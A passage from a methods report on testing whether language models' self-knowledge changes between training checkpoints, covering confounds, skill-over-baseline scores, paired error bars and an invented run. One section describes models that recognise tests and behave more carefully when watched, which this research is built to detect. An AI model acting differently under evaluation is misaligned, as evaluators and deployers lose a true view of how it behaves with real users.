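Different self-reports can also depend on different parts of the same model. Lindsey forced the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident, but it was more likely to say the word was intended if he had injected the "bread" vector into its activations before that word. This effect was strongest at an earlier layer than the one where the model best detected injected thoughts. Training could therefore improve one of these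 abilities without affecting the other.

Activation patching comes closer to ordinary behaviour because it uses activations the model itself produced, though for another prompt. Guo and colleagues compared how much the patches changed a model's behaviour with how much they changed its explanation of a hint's effect. The correlation was 0.89 in the model whose explanations kept up with its changing behaviour and 0.527 in the one whose explanations did not. This suggests that behaviour and explanation shared more computation in the first model. However, the evidence covers one trained skill, and a high correlation does not by itself make an explanation accurate.

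Neither the pretraining studies of OLMo nor the study of its post-training stages tested self-prediction at the same checkpoints. Such a test could begin with the even-or-odd number sequences, which suit even base models. Localisation and self-prediction might improve together just because the model understands questions better. To check this, the experimenter would also have to score each checkpoint on ordinary questions in the same two formats.

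## How a rising score can hide declining self-knowledge

A later checkpoint can score higher on self-prediction than an earlier one even if its self-knowledge has declined, because any of several other changes can raise the score by more than the decline lowers it. The later checkpoint may understand the questions better, give valid answers more often, or behave in ways that are easier for anyone to predict. Its training data may also have contained the test items.

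### Behaviour that is easier to predict

Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probabilities on fewer outputs. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) trained Pythia 2.8B with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The entropy of the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply fell throughout the reinforcement learning, and its sampled answers became more alike in content and style.

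Tomihari offers a partial explanation. The model turns a prompt x into a list of numbers, φ(x), from which its last layer computes the probability of each token. Suppose that it samples token y after prompt x′ and receives a reward r. One part of the resulting update changes the log probabilities after a different prompt, x, in proportion to

r · ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩ · (e_y − π(x′)),

apart from a constant that is the same for every token. Here π(x′) lists the token probabilities after x′, and e_y is 1 for token y and 0 for all others. The term in angle brackets is larger when the two lists φ(x) and φ(x′) point in similar directions. In Pythia they usually do, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 (1 means the same direction). A rewarded token therefore gains probability after unrelated prompts too. Since the model mostly samples tokens it already favours, its existing preferences grow stronger.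 The other part of the update depends on the prompts in a more complicated way and may work against this.

The same change can also make a model easier for outsiders to predict. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base models with chat models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. On their own text, the chat models gave the most probable token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. Probes on a Llama 2 base model's activations also predicted the chat version's upcoming tokens better than probes on the chat version predicted the base model's. These models are old, but the result fits Tomihari's.

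In this invented example, a model's answers become more uniform between two checkpoints.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Self-prediction accuracy | 55% | 74% |
| Accuracy of always guessing the commonest answer | 40% | 70% |
| Skill over that baseline | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The last row comes from

skill = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

Skill is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25 for the early checkpoint and 0.04 / 0.30 = 0.13 for the late one. It falls by almost half even though self-prediction accuracy rises by 19 points.

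The skill formula estimates the share of items, k, on which a model can predict its own answer, assuming it guesses the most common answer on the rest. If the items it can predict are a random sample, its accuracy is k + (1 − k) × baseline, and solving for k gives the formula. Under these assumptions, the early checkpoint could predict its own answer on 25% of items and the late one on only 13%.

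The clearest warning sign is a baseline that rises along with the score. Falling entropy is another, but the experimenter should measure it on the model's own answers to the test items. Li and colleagues found that on text written by people, chat models' predictions were slightly less certain than base models', so entropy measured on human text could rise even while it falls on the model's own answers.

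Skill becomes unstable as the baseline approaches 100%. With a baseline of 95%, ten more correct predictions out of 1,000 raise skill by 0.2. Skill also understates the model's self-knowledge if that knowledge mostly covers items with the most common answer. When the experimenter scores predictions against random samples of behaviour, the noise ceiling should replace the 1 in the denominator of the skill formula, because no predictor can exceed that ceiling.

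Entropy-matched resampling, which Binder and colleagues used, is an alternative. In the example, the late checkpoint gives the most common answer on 700 of 1,000 items. Keeping a random 200 of these and all 300 others lowers the baseline to 40%, the same as for the early checkpoint. A late checkpoint that can predict 13% of its answers from self-knowledge and otherwise guesses the most common one would be right on all 200 items with that answer and about 40 of the 300 others. Its accuracy on the matched set would be 48%, down from the early checkpoint's 55%. A full match would also require the less common answers to be distributed the same way at both checkpoints.

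The results of Binder and colleagues held up under this check, so they probably weren't caused by a more lopsided mix of answers. But resampling discards data, and two models with equal entropy can still differ in how predictable they are. For example, a model that always repeats the last item of a list gives varied answers, yet anyone who knows the rule can predict them. Binder and colleagues use cross-prediction to account for such rules, because a capable second model should learn them too.

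Evidence also suggests that two models' text can be similarly varied but differ in predictability. When Li and colleagues adjusted sampling to make a Llama 2 chat model's text about as diverse as the base model's, the base model was still less confident about its own text. Matching entropy may therefore not remove all of the change in predictability.

### Behaviour that is more typical

If a model answers questions about itself by describing how AI assistants usually behave, its answers will become more accurate if training makes it more like other assistants. The average behaviour of other models will then also predict its behaviour better, even though that average doesn't use the model's answers.

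Blandfort and Pawar found this after fine-tuning models to predict their own rates of agreement. They tested the models on DiscrimEval, which was not used in training. The table gives changes in correlation with measured behaviour. The residual is the change for self-report minus the change for the other models' average. In the last three rows, the models were trained to predict how far their rates differed from a typical model's, rather than the rates themselves.

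| Model and training labels | Change for self-report | Change for other models' average | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, rates | +0.218 | +0.126 | +0.092 |
| Gemma-4-31B, rates | +0.408 | +0.119 | +0.289 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, rates | +0.113 | +0.049 | +0.065 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rates | +0.040 | −0.095 | +0.135 |
| Gemma-4-31B, differences | +0.635 | +0.232 | +0.403 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, differences | +0.135 | +0.027 | +0.108 |
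| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, differences | −0.143 | −0.101 | −0.042 |

The correction removes more than half of Llama's gain in the first row (0.218 − 0.126 = 0.092). When Blandfort and Pawar instead trained Llama with Binder's method, on properties of single answers, the gain left after the correction was essentially zero, so the whole gain in self-report came from behaviour that had become easier to predict.

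The positive residuals suggest that training on rates taught the models something about themselves, but the evidence is uneven. In the study's fuller results, the noise filter excludes DiscrimEval for both Llama runs and for Qwen because their measured behaviour was too unreliable to score, so Gemma's and DeepSeek's residuals deserve more weight. The gains were also narrow, as Gemma's self-report correlation on the sycophancy test fell from −0.11 to −0.34 after training on rates.

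Subtracting one change from the other assumes that self-report gains as much from typical behaviour as the other models' average does. This is usually too generous to the average. Suppose that a self-report p is related to behaviour y only through the average m. Then

r(p,y) = r(p,m) × r(m,y).

If Llama's self-reports correlated at 0.5 with the average, a rise of 0.126 for the average would raise the self-report score by only 0.063, so subtracting the full 0.126 would remove too much.

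The same error inflates the residual when the average becomes a worse predictor. In Llama's second run, behaviour drifted so much that the average's correlation fell from 0.70 to 0.53, and Blandfort and Pawar call the residual uninterpretable. (The fall does not match the DiscrimEval row above, so it probably comes from another evaluation.) Because the average's correlation is subtracted in full, its fall adds 0.17 to the residual, but a self-report that correlated at 0.5 with the average would be expected to lose only 0.085.

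The partial correlation between self-report and behaviour, controlling for the average, avoids this problem because it accounts for how closely the self-reports follow the average. When drift is heavy, it is the safer figure to compare across checkpoints. Like the subtraction, it depends on which other models are in the pool.

### Behaviour that bends to fit the description

A model can also come to match its self-description by changing its behaviour. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct state a rule for how it handled a category of requests, such as those involving personal data, and separately answer a request from that category. The same model then judged whether the answer followed the rule, under eight sets of instructions representing different moral outlooks. Reinforcement learning changed either the rules to fit the answers (explanation training)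 or the answers to fit the rules (behaviour training).

To test the results, Pres and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 400 borderline requests and predict whether the model would refuse each one, with and without the model's stated rule. They used the skill formula above, with accuracy without the rule as the baseline. The accuracies with the rule in this table are calculated from the other two columns.

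| Model | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with the rule | Skill added by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.0% | About 71% | −0.09 |
| After explanation training | 73.2% | About 95% | 0.81 |
| After behaviour training | 78.5% | About 72% | −0.29 |

Behaviour training made the model easier to predict for an outsider who hadn't seen its self-described rule. Accuracy with the rule seems to have risen by a point or two, but the rule became a worse guide relative to having no rule. A control model, trained on judgements of its answers with no stated rule to follow, was even easier to predict when the outsider hadn't seen its self-described rule, at 81.5% accuracy.

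Pres and colleagues think this happened because the original rules were vague. An answer that satisfies a vague rule is usually what people expect of a well-behaved assistant, which Gemini could already predict. They add that the behaviour-trained model may have failed to follow its rules on new requests, and that the skill measure was designed for cases where behaviour stays fixed.

To detect this confound, the experimenter can score the earlier checkpoint's descriptions against the later checkpoint's behaviour. If the score rises by as much as it did with the new descriptions, the behaviour has moved towards the old descriptions. The experimenter can then have an outsider predict the model's behaviour without seeing its descriptions, to measure how much of the gain anyone could achieve.

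These checks can make a useful change look like a failure. After behaviour training, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench, a safety test, fell from 15% to 0.5%. Reliably refusing dangerous requests is desirable, but it also makes a model easier to predict, so the model's stated rule can do little to improve the predictions.

If a model's behaviour changes to match its self-reports, whether its self-knowledge has improved depends partly on the definition. If self-reports only have to match behaviour, any closer match counts. A closer match is also useful, because a user who believes the model's statement will be right more often. People sometimes make their self-descriptions true in the same way, for example when someone says "I never drive after drinking" and then keeps to it.

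The behaviour-training result does not count as introspection under the two stricter definitions. The outsider's predictions improved without the rule, and nothing suggests that the model gained access to anything new.

The case would be harder to interpret if the model stated an unusual rule, such as refusing to write poems about living people, and then began to follow it. An outsider who had not read the rule would fail to predict the refusals, so the self-specific advantage would rise, even though anyone who had read the rule could predict them just as well as the model. This gain is better reported as greater consistency, separately from any evidence of self-knowledge.

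Keeping behaviour fixed avoids the problem. In another experiment, Pres and colleagues taught a model to produce flips of 100 named coins with different biases. They then trained it to state the bias of 40 coins from its own flips, with a penalty to limit changes in the flips themselves. They scored its statements with

R² = 1 − Σ(p̂ − p)² / Σ(p − p̄)²,

where p̂ is the stated bias, p is the actual share of heads and p̄ is the average share over all coins. This is again skill over a baseline, here the strategy of stating the average bias for every coin. On ten coins that played no part in this second stage of training, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64. Because the penalty held the flips roughly constant, most of the improvement must have come from the statements. Ordinary post-training cannot use this solution, since its purpose is to change behaviour.

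### Descriptions too vague to be wrong

When Pres and colleagues rewarded consistency without further restrictions, the model often gave the rule "be safe" for every kind of request. That rule fits almost anything the model does, so a score based on agreement can rise as the model's description of itself becomes less informative.

Test items can have the same effect. Qwen3-8B complied with nearly all the requests in the training set, so the judges rarely had a reason to disagree, and its consistency score was high from the start. A vague rule and a precise one would have scored about the same, because the requests didn't test when the model would refuse.

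A consistency score can rise while an outside reader of the model's description still cannot predict its individual answers. The remedy is to score those predictions, both on requests the model refuses and on requests it answers. Pres and colleagues also asked for specific criteria instead of general principles. When Gemini used a stated rule to write requests the model should refuse, the model refused 92% of them after explanation training, up from 36%.

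However, this makes the score depend on the reader. A strong reader may fill the gaps in a vague description with its own knowledge of chatbots, so the comparison without the description is necessary. The reader also has to be the same at every checkpoint.

### A better reader of test items

A checkpoint may get better at predicting how any model is likely to respond to an item. This skill raises its scores for predicting both itself and other models.

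Blandfort and Pawar compared the self-prediction scores of their twelve model entries with their accuracy on 1,140 exam questions. More accurate models tended to predict their own behaviour better from a description (correlation 0.48), but with only twelve entries this could easily be chance. When the models predicted from the exact test questions, the correlation was 0.04. Frontier models' predictions from the exact questions fitted the behaviour of smaller models about as well as their own, with a difference in favour of their own of −0.01 without reasoning and +0.03 with it. There was no sign that more capable models knew themselves better.

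The best control is to have every checkpoint also predict the recorded behaviour of a fixed set of other models. Suppose an early checkpoint predicts itself with 50% accuracy and the other models with 45%, and a later one scores 65% and 60%. Both scores have risen by 15 points, so better reading of the items could explain the whole gain.

The similarity objection implies that this control can also hide a real improvement, because a checkpoint that gets better at simulating itself may also get better at predicting similar models. Items on which the other models behave differently from the checkpoint help to separate better self-prediction from better prediction of other models.

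### Memorised self-descriptions

Pretraining text contains many descriptions of how AI assistants behave, and later training data may include documents about the model being tested. A model can describe itself correctly by repeating what it read. As Blandfort and Pawar point out, an invented answer, a sincere description learned second-hand and a consistent misreport can all produce the same transcript.

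The model has probably memorised its self-descriptions if it describes itself well on behaviours that its training text discusses and poorly on similar ones that the text doesn't mention. Memorisation is also likely if a description stays the same after the behaviour changes. If the training text is public, the experimenter can search it and score the self-descriptions separately for behaviours it does and doesn't discuss. If it isn't, the experimenter can fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint to change one narrow behaviour and see whether the copy's self-description changes too.

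Neither method is conclusive. Behaviours that people write about may be easier to predict for other reasons, and a failure to follow the change might mean only that the model cannot describe that behaviour. A search for exact wording will also miss paraphrases. A memorised description can still be true and useful, but it is not evidence of introspection under Binder's definition.

### Test items in the training data

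Leaked test items can raise the score even if the training data contain only the object-level questions and their standard answers, with no self-predictions for the model to recall. The model will give the standard answers more often, which makes its behaviour more uniform and easier to predict. Later checkpoints have had more chances to train on the items, so a leak can look like steady progress.

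Blandfort and Pawar used nine public evaluations and argue that any familiarity with them should have made self-prediction easier, so a leak into the training data would strengthen their negative result. If a checkpoint study finds a gain, however, a leak could explain the gain instead.

New items can reveal the difference if the experimenter tests both checkpoints on them. In this invented example, the late checkpoint has seen the public items.

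| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public items | 60% | 72% | 12 points |
| New items | 58% | 61% | 3 points |

The early checkpoint scores 2 points lower on the new items than on the public ones, so the new items are slightly harder for it. The late checkpoint scores 11 points lower, so about 9 points of its gain on the public items probably come from familiarity.

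New items may not measure the same behaviour as the originals. Blandfort and Pawar had a language model write new scenarios from a description of each test condition, then ran the tested models on them. Rates on the new scenarios correlated with rates on the original items at only 0.14 on average. Showing the original items to the model that wrote the scenarios did not help (0.11). It is therefore safer to split one set of items at random before the run and keep half private than to write replacements afterwards.

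### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, the experimenter may compare its self-predictions with behaviour that users will never see. Suppose an early checkpoint breaks a rule in 8% of cases, both in tests and in use, and predicts 0%. A later checkpoint also predicts 0%, but it recognises the tests and breaks the rule in 0% of test cases and 6% of real ones. The measured error falls from 8 percentage points to 0, while the error in real use falls only from 8 to 6.

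Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their controls cannot detect whether a model has recognised the test, so the frontier models that never used a forbidden tool may have avoided it because they knew they were being tested.

If a harmful behaviour disappears from obvious tests but persists in less obvious ones, that is a strong warning that the model may be recognising tests. Written reasoning that mentions a test is another, although the absence of such a mention proves little. The most direct control is to score the same predictions against behaviour on obvious tests and against behaviour on ordinary user requests, or on test items that closely resemble them.

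Even realistic items may contain clues that the experimenter has missed, and measuring rare behaviours takes many samples of real use. The hypothetical question may also suggest a test to the model. The model could then correctly predict how it behaves when tested, which is a kind of self-knowledge but not the kind a developer needs before deployment.

### Self-reports that point the wrong way

Some models in the study by Blandfort and Pawar rated themselves as most resistant to pushback in the subjects where they gave way most. Such self-reports correlate negatively with behaviour, but they still contain information about it. If training turned them into noise, the correlation might rise from −0.3 to 0, and the model would appear to have improved even though its self-reports had lost that information.

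A reliably negative score at the earlier checkpoint is a sign that a later rise may hide a decline in self-knowledge. To correct for this, the experimenter can use some conditions to decide whether to reverse the model's answers, then apply that decision to the remaining conditions. In one sycophancy test, in which models saw the exact questions and chose which of two situations would make them give way more often, this correction raised the correlation from 0.23 to 0.35.

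The correction is unsuitable as a general replacement for the raw score. Across all the evaluations, it slightly lowered the average for most methods, partly because a small set of conditions sometimes gave the wrong direction. It also measures information that only an experimenter with behavioural records can use, so someone who takes the model at its word will still be misled.

### When a falling score is misleading

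The same confounds can also make accuracy fall while self-knowledge improves. Suppose training gives a model a wider range of answers, so that the accuracy of always guessing the most common one falls from 70% to 40%. If self-prediction accuracy falls from 74% to 58%, skill rises from 0.13 to 0.30, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would report a loss of self-knowledge.

Something similar happened when Blandfort and Pawar turned on reasoning in Claude Sonnet 5. The correlation between its self-report and its behaviour fell by 0.16, but the correlation between the other models' average self-report and that same behaviour fell by 0.22. Reasoning had made Claude's behaviour less typical, so a generic self-description fitted it less well. The drop of 0.16 is therefore poor evidence that the model knew less about itself. The same applies to DeepSeek's last row in the DiscrimEval table,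 where most of the fall of 0.143 was matched by a fall of 0.101 for the average.

A falling score may also mislead if the baseline or other models' scores fall at the same time. The same corrections apply as for a rise, and they are no more exact. If the other models' average accuracy falls, subtracting that change can make unchanged self-report accuracy look like a gain, as in Llama's second run. Evaluators should therefore report the raw scores alongside the corrected ones.

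### Confounds, signs and controls

The two corrections overlap because more typical behaviour is often also more uniform. Subtracting both the rise in the most-common-answer baseline and the rise in the other models' average could remove the same effect twice, so each corrected score should be reported separately.

| Confound | Sign | Control |
|---|---|---|
| More uniform behaviour | The commonest-answer baseline rises with the score | Skill over the baseline, or an entropy-matched set of items |
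| More typical behaviour | Other models' average behaviour predicts the checkpoint better | The residual, or the partial correlation if behaviour has drifted a lot |
| Behaviour bends to fit the description | Old descriptions fit the new behaviour | An outsider who predicts without the description |
| Vague descriptions | Consistency is high, but readers cannot predict single answers | Prediction of items that the model refuses and items that it answers |
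| Better reading of test items | The checkpoint also predicts other models better | A fixed set of other models to predict |
| Memorised self-descriptions | Accuracy is high only on behaviours that the training text discusses | Undocumented behaviours, or a deliberate change in behaviour |
| Leaked test items | The gain is much larger on public items than on private ones | A private half of the original items, tested at both checkpoints |
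| Test recognition | Behaviour differs between obvious tests and ordinary use | Behaviour on realistic or real requests |
| Reversed self-reports | The earlier correlation is reliably below zero | A direction learned on separate conditions |
| More varied behaviour (the score falls) | The baseline or outsiders' scores fall too | The same corrections, reported beside the raw scores |
| More valid answers | The share of valid answers rises | Accuracy on items that both checkpoints answered |
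| A more willing "yes" to injections | "Detected and named" rises, but so do false alarms | Trials with no injection |

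## Deciding whether self-knowledge changed between two checkpoints

Once the experimenter has checked two checkpoints for these confounds, the remaining question is whether the difference between them is larger than chance would produce. The quantity to test is the change in self-specific advantage on the same items. If A(t,t) is checkpoint t's accuracy at predicting itself and O(t) is the outside predictor's accuracy for that checkpoint, the change is

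[A(2,2) − O(2)] − [A(1,1) − O(1)].

If the self-prediction score rises from 60% to 70% and the outsider's from 56% to 65%, the advantage grows by only 1 percentage point, from 4 to 5.

This figure can be misleading on its own, so the experimenter should report it alongside the raw self-prediction score, the outsider's score, the behavioural drift and the noise ceiling.

### Standard errors for paired predictions

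Suppose that both predictors answer the same 1,000 items. Both are right on 480 and both are wrong on 320. Only the self-predictor is right on 120, and only the outsider on 80. The advantage is (120 − 80) / 1,000, or 4 points. Its standard error depends on the 200 items where exactly one of them is right:

SE = √{[0.20 − 0.04²] / 1,000} = 0.014, or 1.4 points.

The 95% interval is the advantage plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.2 to 6.8 points here. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired calculation whenever two models answer the same questions. Treating 60% and 56% as two unrelated scores would give a standard error of 2.2 points, too large to distinguish the advantage from zero. Guo and colleagues use a related method, the exact McNemar test, which treats each of the 200 disagreements as a coin toss and computes the probability of a split at least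 as uneven as 120 to 80. Here that probability is about 0.6%.

A change in advantage is noisier than a single advantage. If the advantage at each checkpoint has a standard error of 1.4 points and the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the change is √(1.4² + 1.4²), or about 2.0 points. A measured change of less than about 4 points therefore cannot be distinguished from noise.

The test would miss a true change of 4 points about half the time, because chance would push the measured change below the threshold. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. Here that is 5.6 points. Detecting a true change of 4 points with the same reliability would take about 1,950 items, and a change of 2 points about 7,800. Miller calculates that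 969 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference between two models under typical conditions. Detecting a change in advantage takes more questions because it combines four scores.

### Reused items and item families

The figure of 2.0 assumes independence, but the two checkpoints answer the same items. An item that favoured the self-predictor at the first checkpoint will often do so again at the second. If ρ is the correlation between the two checkpoints' item-by-item advantages, the standard error of the change is

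√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ SE₁ SE₂).

If the two checkpoints' advantages on the same items have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the standard error of the change in average advantage falls from 2.0 points, its value at ρ = 0, to 1.4 points. A change of about 2.8 points, or two standard errors, is then enough to conclude that self-knowledge changed. The experimenter doesn't need to guess ρ, because subtracting the first checkpoint's advantage from the second's on each of the 1,000 items and computing the standard error of the mean difference accounts for it. After a training stage that changed a lot of behaviour, ρ may be close to zero, and reusing items will help very little.

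Related items, such as ten number sequences from one template or six paraphrases of one question, provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated items. When Miller accounted for such groups, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and nearly doubled on a mathematics test that repeats each problem in several languages.

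The remedy is to resample whole families of items:

1. Draw families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set.
2. For each family drawn, keep all its items, with both predictors' results at both checkpoints.
3. Compute the change in advantage on this resampled set.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Kaplan uses 30 questions in six paraphrases each and counts the questions as the independent units. The choice of unit affects how large a change must be to count as real. For example, if the 1,000 items come from 100 families of ten and the item-by-item changes within a family correlate at 0.2, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.2), or 1.67, so the threshold for a real change rises from about 4 points to 6.5.

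For behavioural rates, the number of conditions matters more than the number of samples behind each rate. A correlation of 0.5 across 33 conditions has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.7. With seven conditions, as in the τ² test sets, the interval is roughly −0.4 to 0.9. Blandfort and Pawar deal with this by averaging over many combinations of model and evaluation. A study of one training run has only one model, so it needs evaluations with more conditions.

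Sampling each item several times reduces the noise from the model's varying answers but not the noise from the choice of items. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The experimenter should average the samples for each item before computing the standard error, because counting them as separate items would make it too small.

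Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for averaging repeated samples. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, each chance rounds to 0 or 1, so the total variance is the same as with a single ordinary sample per question, and repeating the questions cannot reduce it.

### Noise from training and from the test setup

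An interval computed from test items shows whether two particular checkpoints differ on this kind of question, but not whether repeating the training between them would produce the same difference. Scores also fluctuate during training for reasons unrelated to the skill being measured.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with about a billion weights. They also trained ten such models with different starting weights and ten with the data in different orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between neighbouring checkpoints also varied more between starting weights (R² = 0.82) and data orders (R² = 0.86). A developer who cannot repeat a training run can therefore use the variation between its last few checkpoints as a rough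 indication of how much scores would vary between runs. The study did not include self-prediction, so this relation needs to be checked for self-prediction before anyone relies on it.

A smooth training curve can still be misleading. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that every checkpoint on such a curve answers the same questions. If those questions happen to favour one kind of model, the whole curve shifts without showing any scatter. The interval computed across questions accounts for this error, whereas the scatter between checkpoints reflects only errors that differ from one checkpoint to the next.

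Averaging results over neighbouring checkpoints reduces the scatter. Wang compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, using 500 programming tasks. With one answer per task, the runs differed by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5. For self-prediction, the experimenter would score each checkpoint's predictions against behaviour newly elicited from that same checkpoint, then average the five scores. This makes sense near the end of a training stage, when the model is changing slowly, but at the start of a new stage it would combine results from quite different models.

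Fine-tuned copies and retrained outsiders also add noise. If this noise alone gives the change in advantage a standard deviation of 3 points, as in the earlier example, the combined standard deviation, including item noise, is √(3² + 2²), or 3.6 points, and the threshold rises from 4 to about 7 points. Averaging three runs of each model lowers the threshold to about 5.

The real spread can be larger or much smaller, and it has to be measured for the task in question:

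- In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tuned a model with 35 billion weights, the standard deviation between random seeds was about 4.4 points, and the seeds made more difference than any change to the data or the training recipe. With that much noise, detecting a 5-point effect 90% of the time would take about 17 runs of each version. Yet the language and length of the model's reasoning barely varied between the same seeds.
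- *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies from 66.5% to 69.9% over four seeds of one training method, and from 52.0% to 52.2% over three seeds of another, on the same trivia questions.
- *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), on speech models, calculates that two single runs must differ by 2.77 standard deviations before the difference exceeds seed noise. The number of runs needed to detect a given effect changed from five to one between two training settings.

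The test setup also adds error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that when a language model graded the answers, ordinary standard errors were 53–70% too small because they left out variation from the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. Adding test items does not remove this error. Using the same judge at both checkpoints cancels much of it, provided that the judge treats both checkpoints' answers alike.

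Kaplan also found that an unmodified model's readings varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. The experimenter should therefore run both checkpoints on the same server, along with a null test that samples one checkpoint twice and compares the two sets, where the true difference is zero. In Kaplan's study of self-interested answers, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 such comparisons, as expected by chance. If a checkpoint study's intervals exclude zero much more often than that in null tests, they are too narrow.

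### Many checkpoints, many comparisons

Ten checkpoints make 45 pairs. If nothing changed and the experimenter tested every pair at the 5% level, about two would appear to differ by chance. Reporting only the most striking pair would then probably produce a false finding.

The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for multiple comparisons by testing all pairs of checkpoints and adjusting the results together. One of its methods, Holm's procedure, sorts the p-values (the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed) from smallest to largest. With 45 pairs, the smallest must be below 0.05/45, the next below 0.05/44, and so on. Once one fails, all later ones fail too. Because this is strict, it is better to name a few comparisons in advance, such as the beginning and end of each training stage. With three comparisons, the smallest p-value only has to be below 0.017.

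Another option is to test first whether any of the checkpoints differ. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired method to several models on the same items and uses a mixed-effects model to account for related items. With only two models, the test reduces to the ordinary paired test.

### Fixing settings and claims in advance

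Corrections of this kind cover only the comparisons that the experimenter reports, not the prompts, outsiders or scoring rules that the experimenter tried and dropped. Rubin and colleagues say that they chose the main setting for their checkpoint comparison after inspecting a wider sweep. They also say that some of their error bars do not represent three independent experiments, because they reused the same three data seeds to select the settings. These disclosures let readers take the selection into account.

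Blandfort and Pawar tuned every method on a development set, then wrote down each main claim before scoring any predictions on the test set. For each claim, they recorded the expected direction, a numerical limit calculated from the development result by a fixed rule, and the wording they would use if the claim failed. They then scored the test set once.

Nine of the 13 prespecified outcomes held, one held partly and three did not. The self-specific advantage that had seemed concentrated in two evaluations disappeared. Showing exact test items to the model that wrote practice scenarios improved predictions by 0.22 on the development set but changed them by −0.01 on the test set. The estimates that changed most between the two sets were generally those based on the fewest conditions.

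The third failure was different. They had expected to show that frontier models' self-reports were better than smaller models' by less than 0.05. The measured difference was only 0.02, but its interval ran from −0.12 to +0.17, so they could report finding no improvement but could not conclude that any improvement was small.

A checkpoint study also needs to distinguish evidence of no meaningful change from a failure to detect one. Suppose the developer decides in advance that a change of less than 3 points in either direction doesn't matter. To claim "no meaningful change", the developer then needs the whole 95% confidence interval to lie between −3 and +3. With 1,000 items and a standard error of 2.0 points, the interval is almost 8 points wide, so the study couldn't support that claim even if the measured change were zero. Working this out before the run keeps the developer from mistaking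 a weak test for evidence of stability.

The plan should name the checkpoints to compare, the items, the prompts, the outsider, the smallest change that matters and the correction for multiple comparisons. The developer can settle these details using an earlier run or separate development items. If the developer uses test scores during a long run to decide which checkpoint to keep or how to continue training, the test set gradually becomes a development set. Keeping part of the test set unscored until the end of the run provides an independent check.

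### An invented run

This table shows an invented run with a starting checkpoint, 0, and four later ones, each compared with the one before. All five answer the same 1,000 unrelated items. The outsider is a frozen model given the same fresh examples of each checkpoint's behaviour as the checkpoint itself. The intervals use a standard error of 2.0 points. Each checkpoint also predicts the behaviour of a fixed set of other models, and its accuracy stays close to 47% throughout.

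| Checkpoint | Self-prediction score | Outsider's score | Advantage | Change in advantage (95% interval) | Items on which behaviour changed | Match with previous checkpoint's behaviour | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 48% | 2 points | | | | 90% |
| 1 | 58% | 49% | 9 points | +7 (+3 to +11) | 8% | 55% | 90% |
| 2 | 70% | 61% | 9 points | 0 (−4 to +4) | 25% | 57% | 97% |
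| 3 | 62% | 61% | 1 point | −8 (−12 to −4) | 20% | 71% | 97% |
| 4 | 66% | 62% | 4 points | +3 (−1 to +7) | 5% | 64% | 97% |

Checkpoint 1 shows a real gain in self-knowledge. Its self-prediction score rises by 8 points, while the outsider's score rises by only 1 and the noise ceiling stays the same. The checkpoint probably didn't just get better at reading test items in general, because it has not improved at predicting other models.

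Checkpoint 2 has the largest rise in the raw score, 12 points, but the outsider gains the same 12 points and the ceiling rises too, so the checkpoint's behaviour has become easier for anyone to predict. The model's advantage over the outsider stays at 9 points. It had less room to grow, because the gap between the outsider's score and the ceiling shrank from 41 points to 36, but even as a share of that gap it only went from 22% to 25%, which is hardly a change. The interval still allows a gain or loss of up to 4 points.

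Checkpoint 3 has a stale self-description. Its predictions match checkpoint 2's behaviour 71% of the time and its own only 62%. The difference comes entirely from the 200 items on which behaviour changed, where 130 predictions match the old behaviour and 40 the new. The 9-point gap has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so it is very unlikely to be noise. The raw score alone shows a moderate fall, which harder items could also cause, but the outsider did as well as before.

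The results for checkpoint 4 are too noisy to show whether the advantage changed. It may have recovered by as much as 7 points or fallen slightly. To detect a true change of 3 points 80% of the time, the developer would need about 3,500 items, or fewer if the item-by-item results correlate between the two checkpoints. Until then, the developer should report the result as undecided.

With Holm's procedure for four planned comparisons, the changes at checkpoints 1 and 3 remain significant.

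### A cheaper schedule

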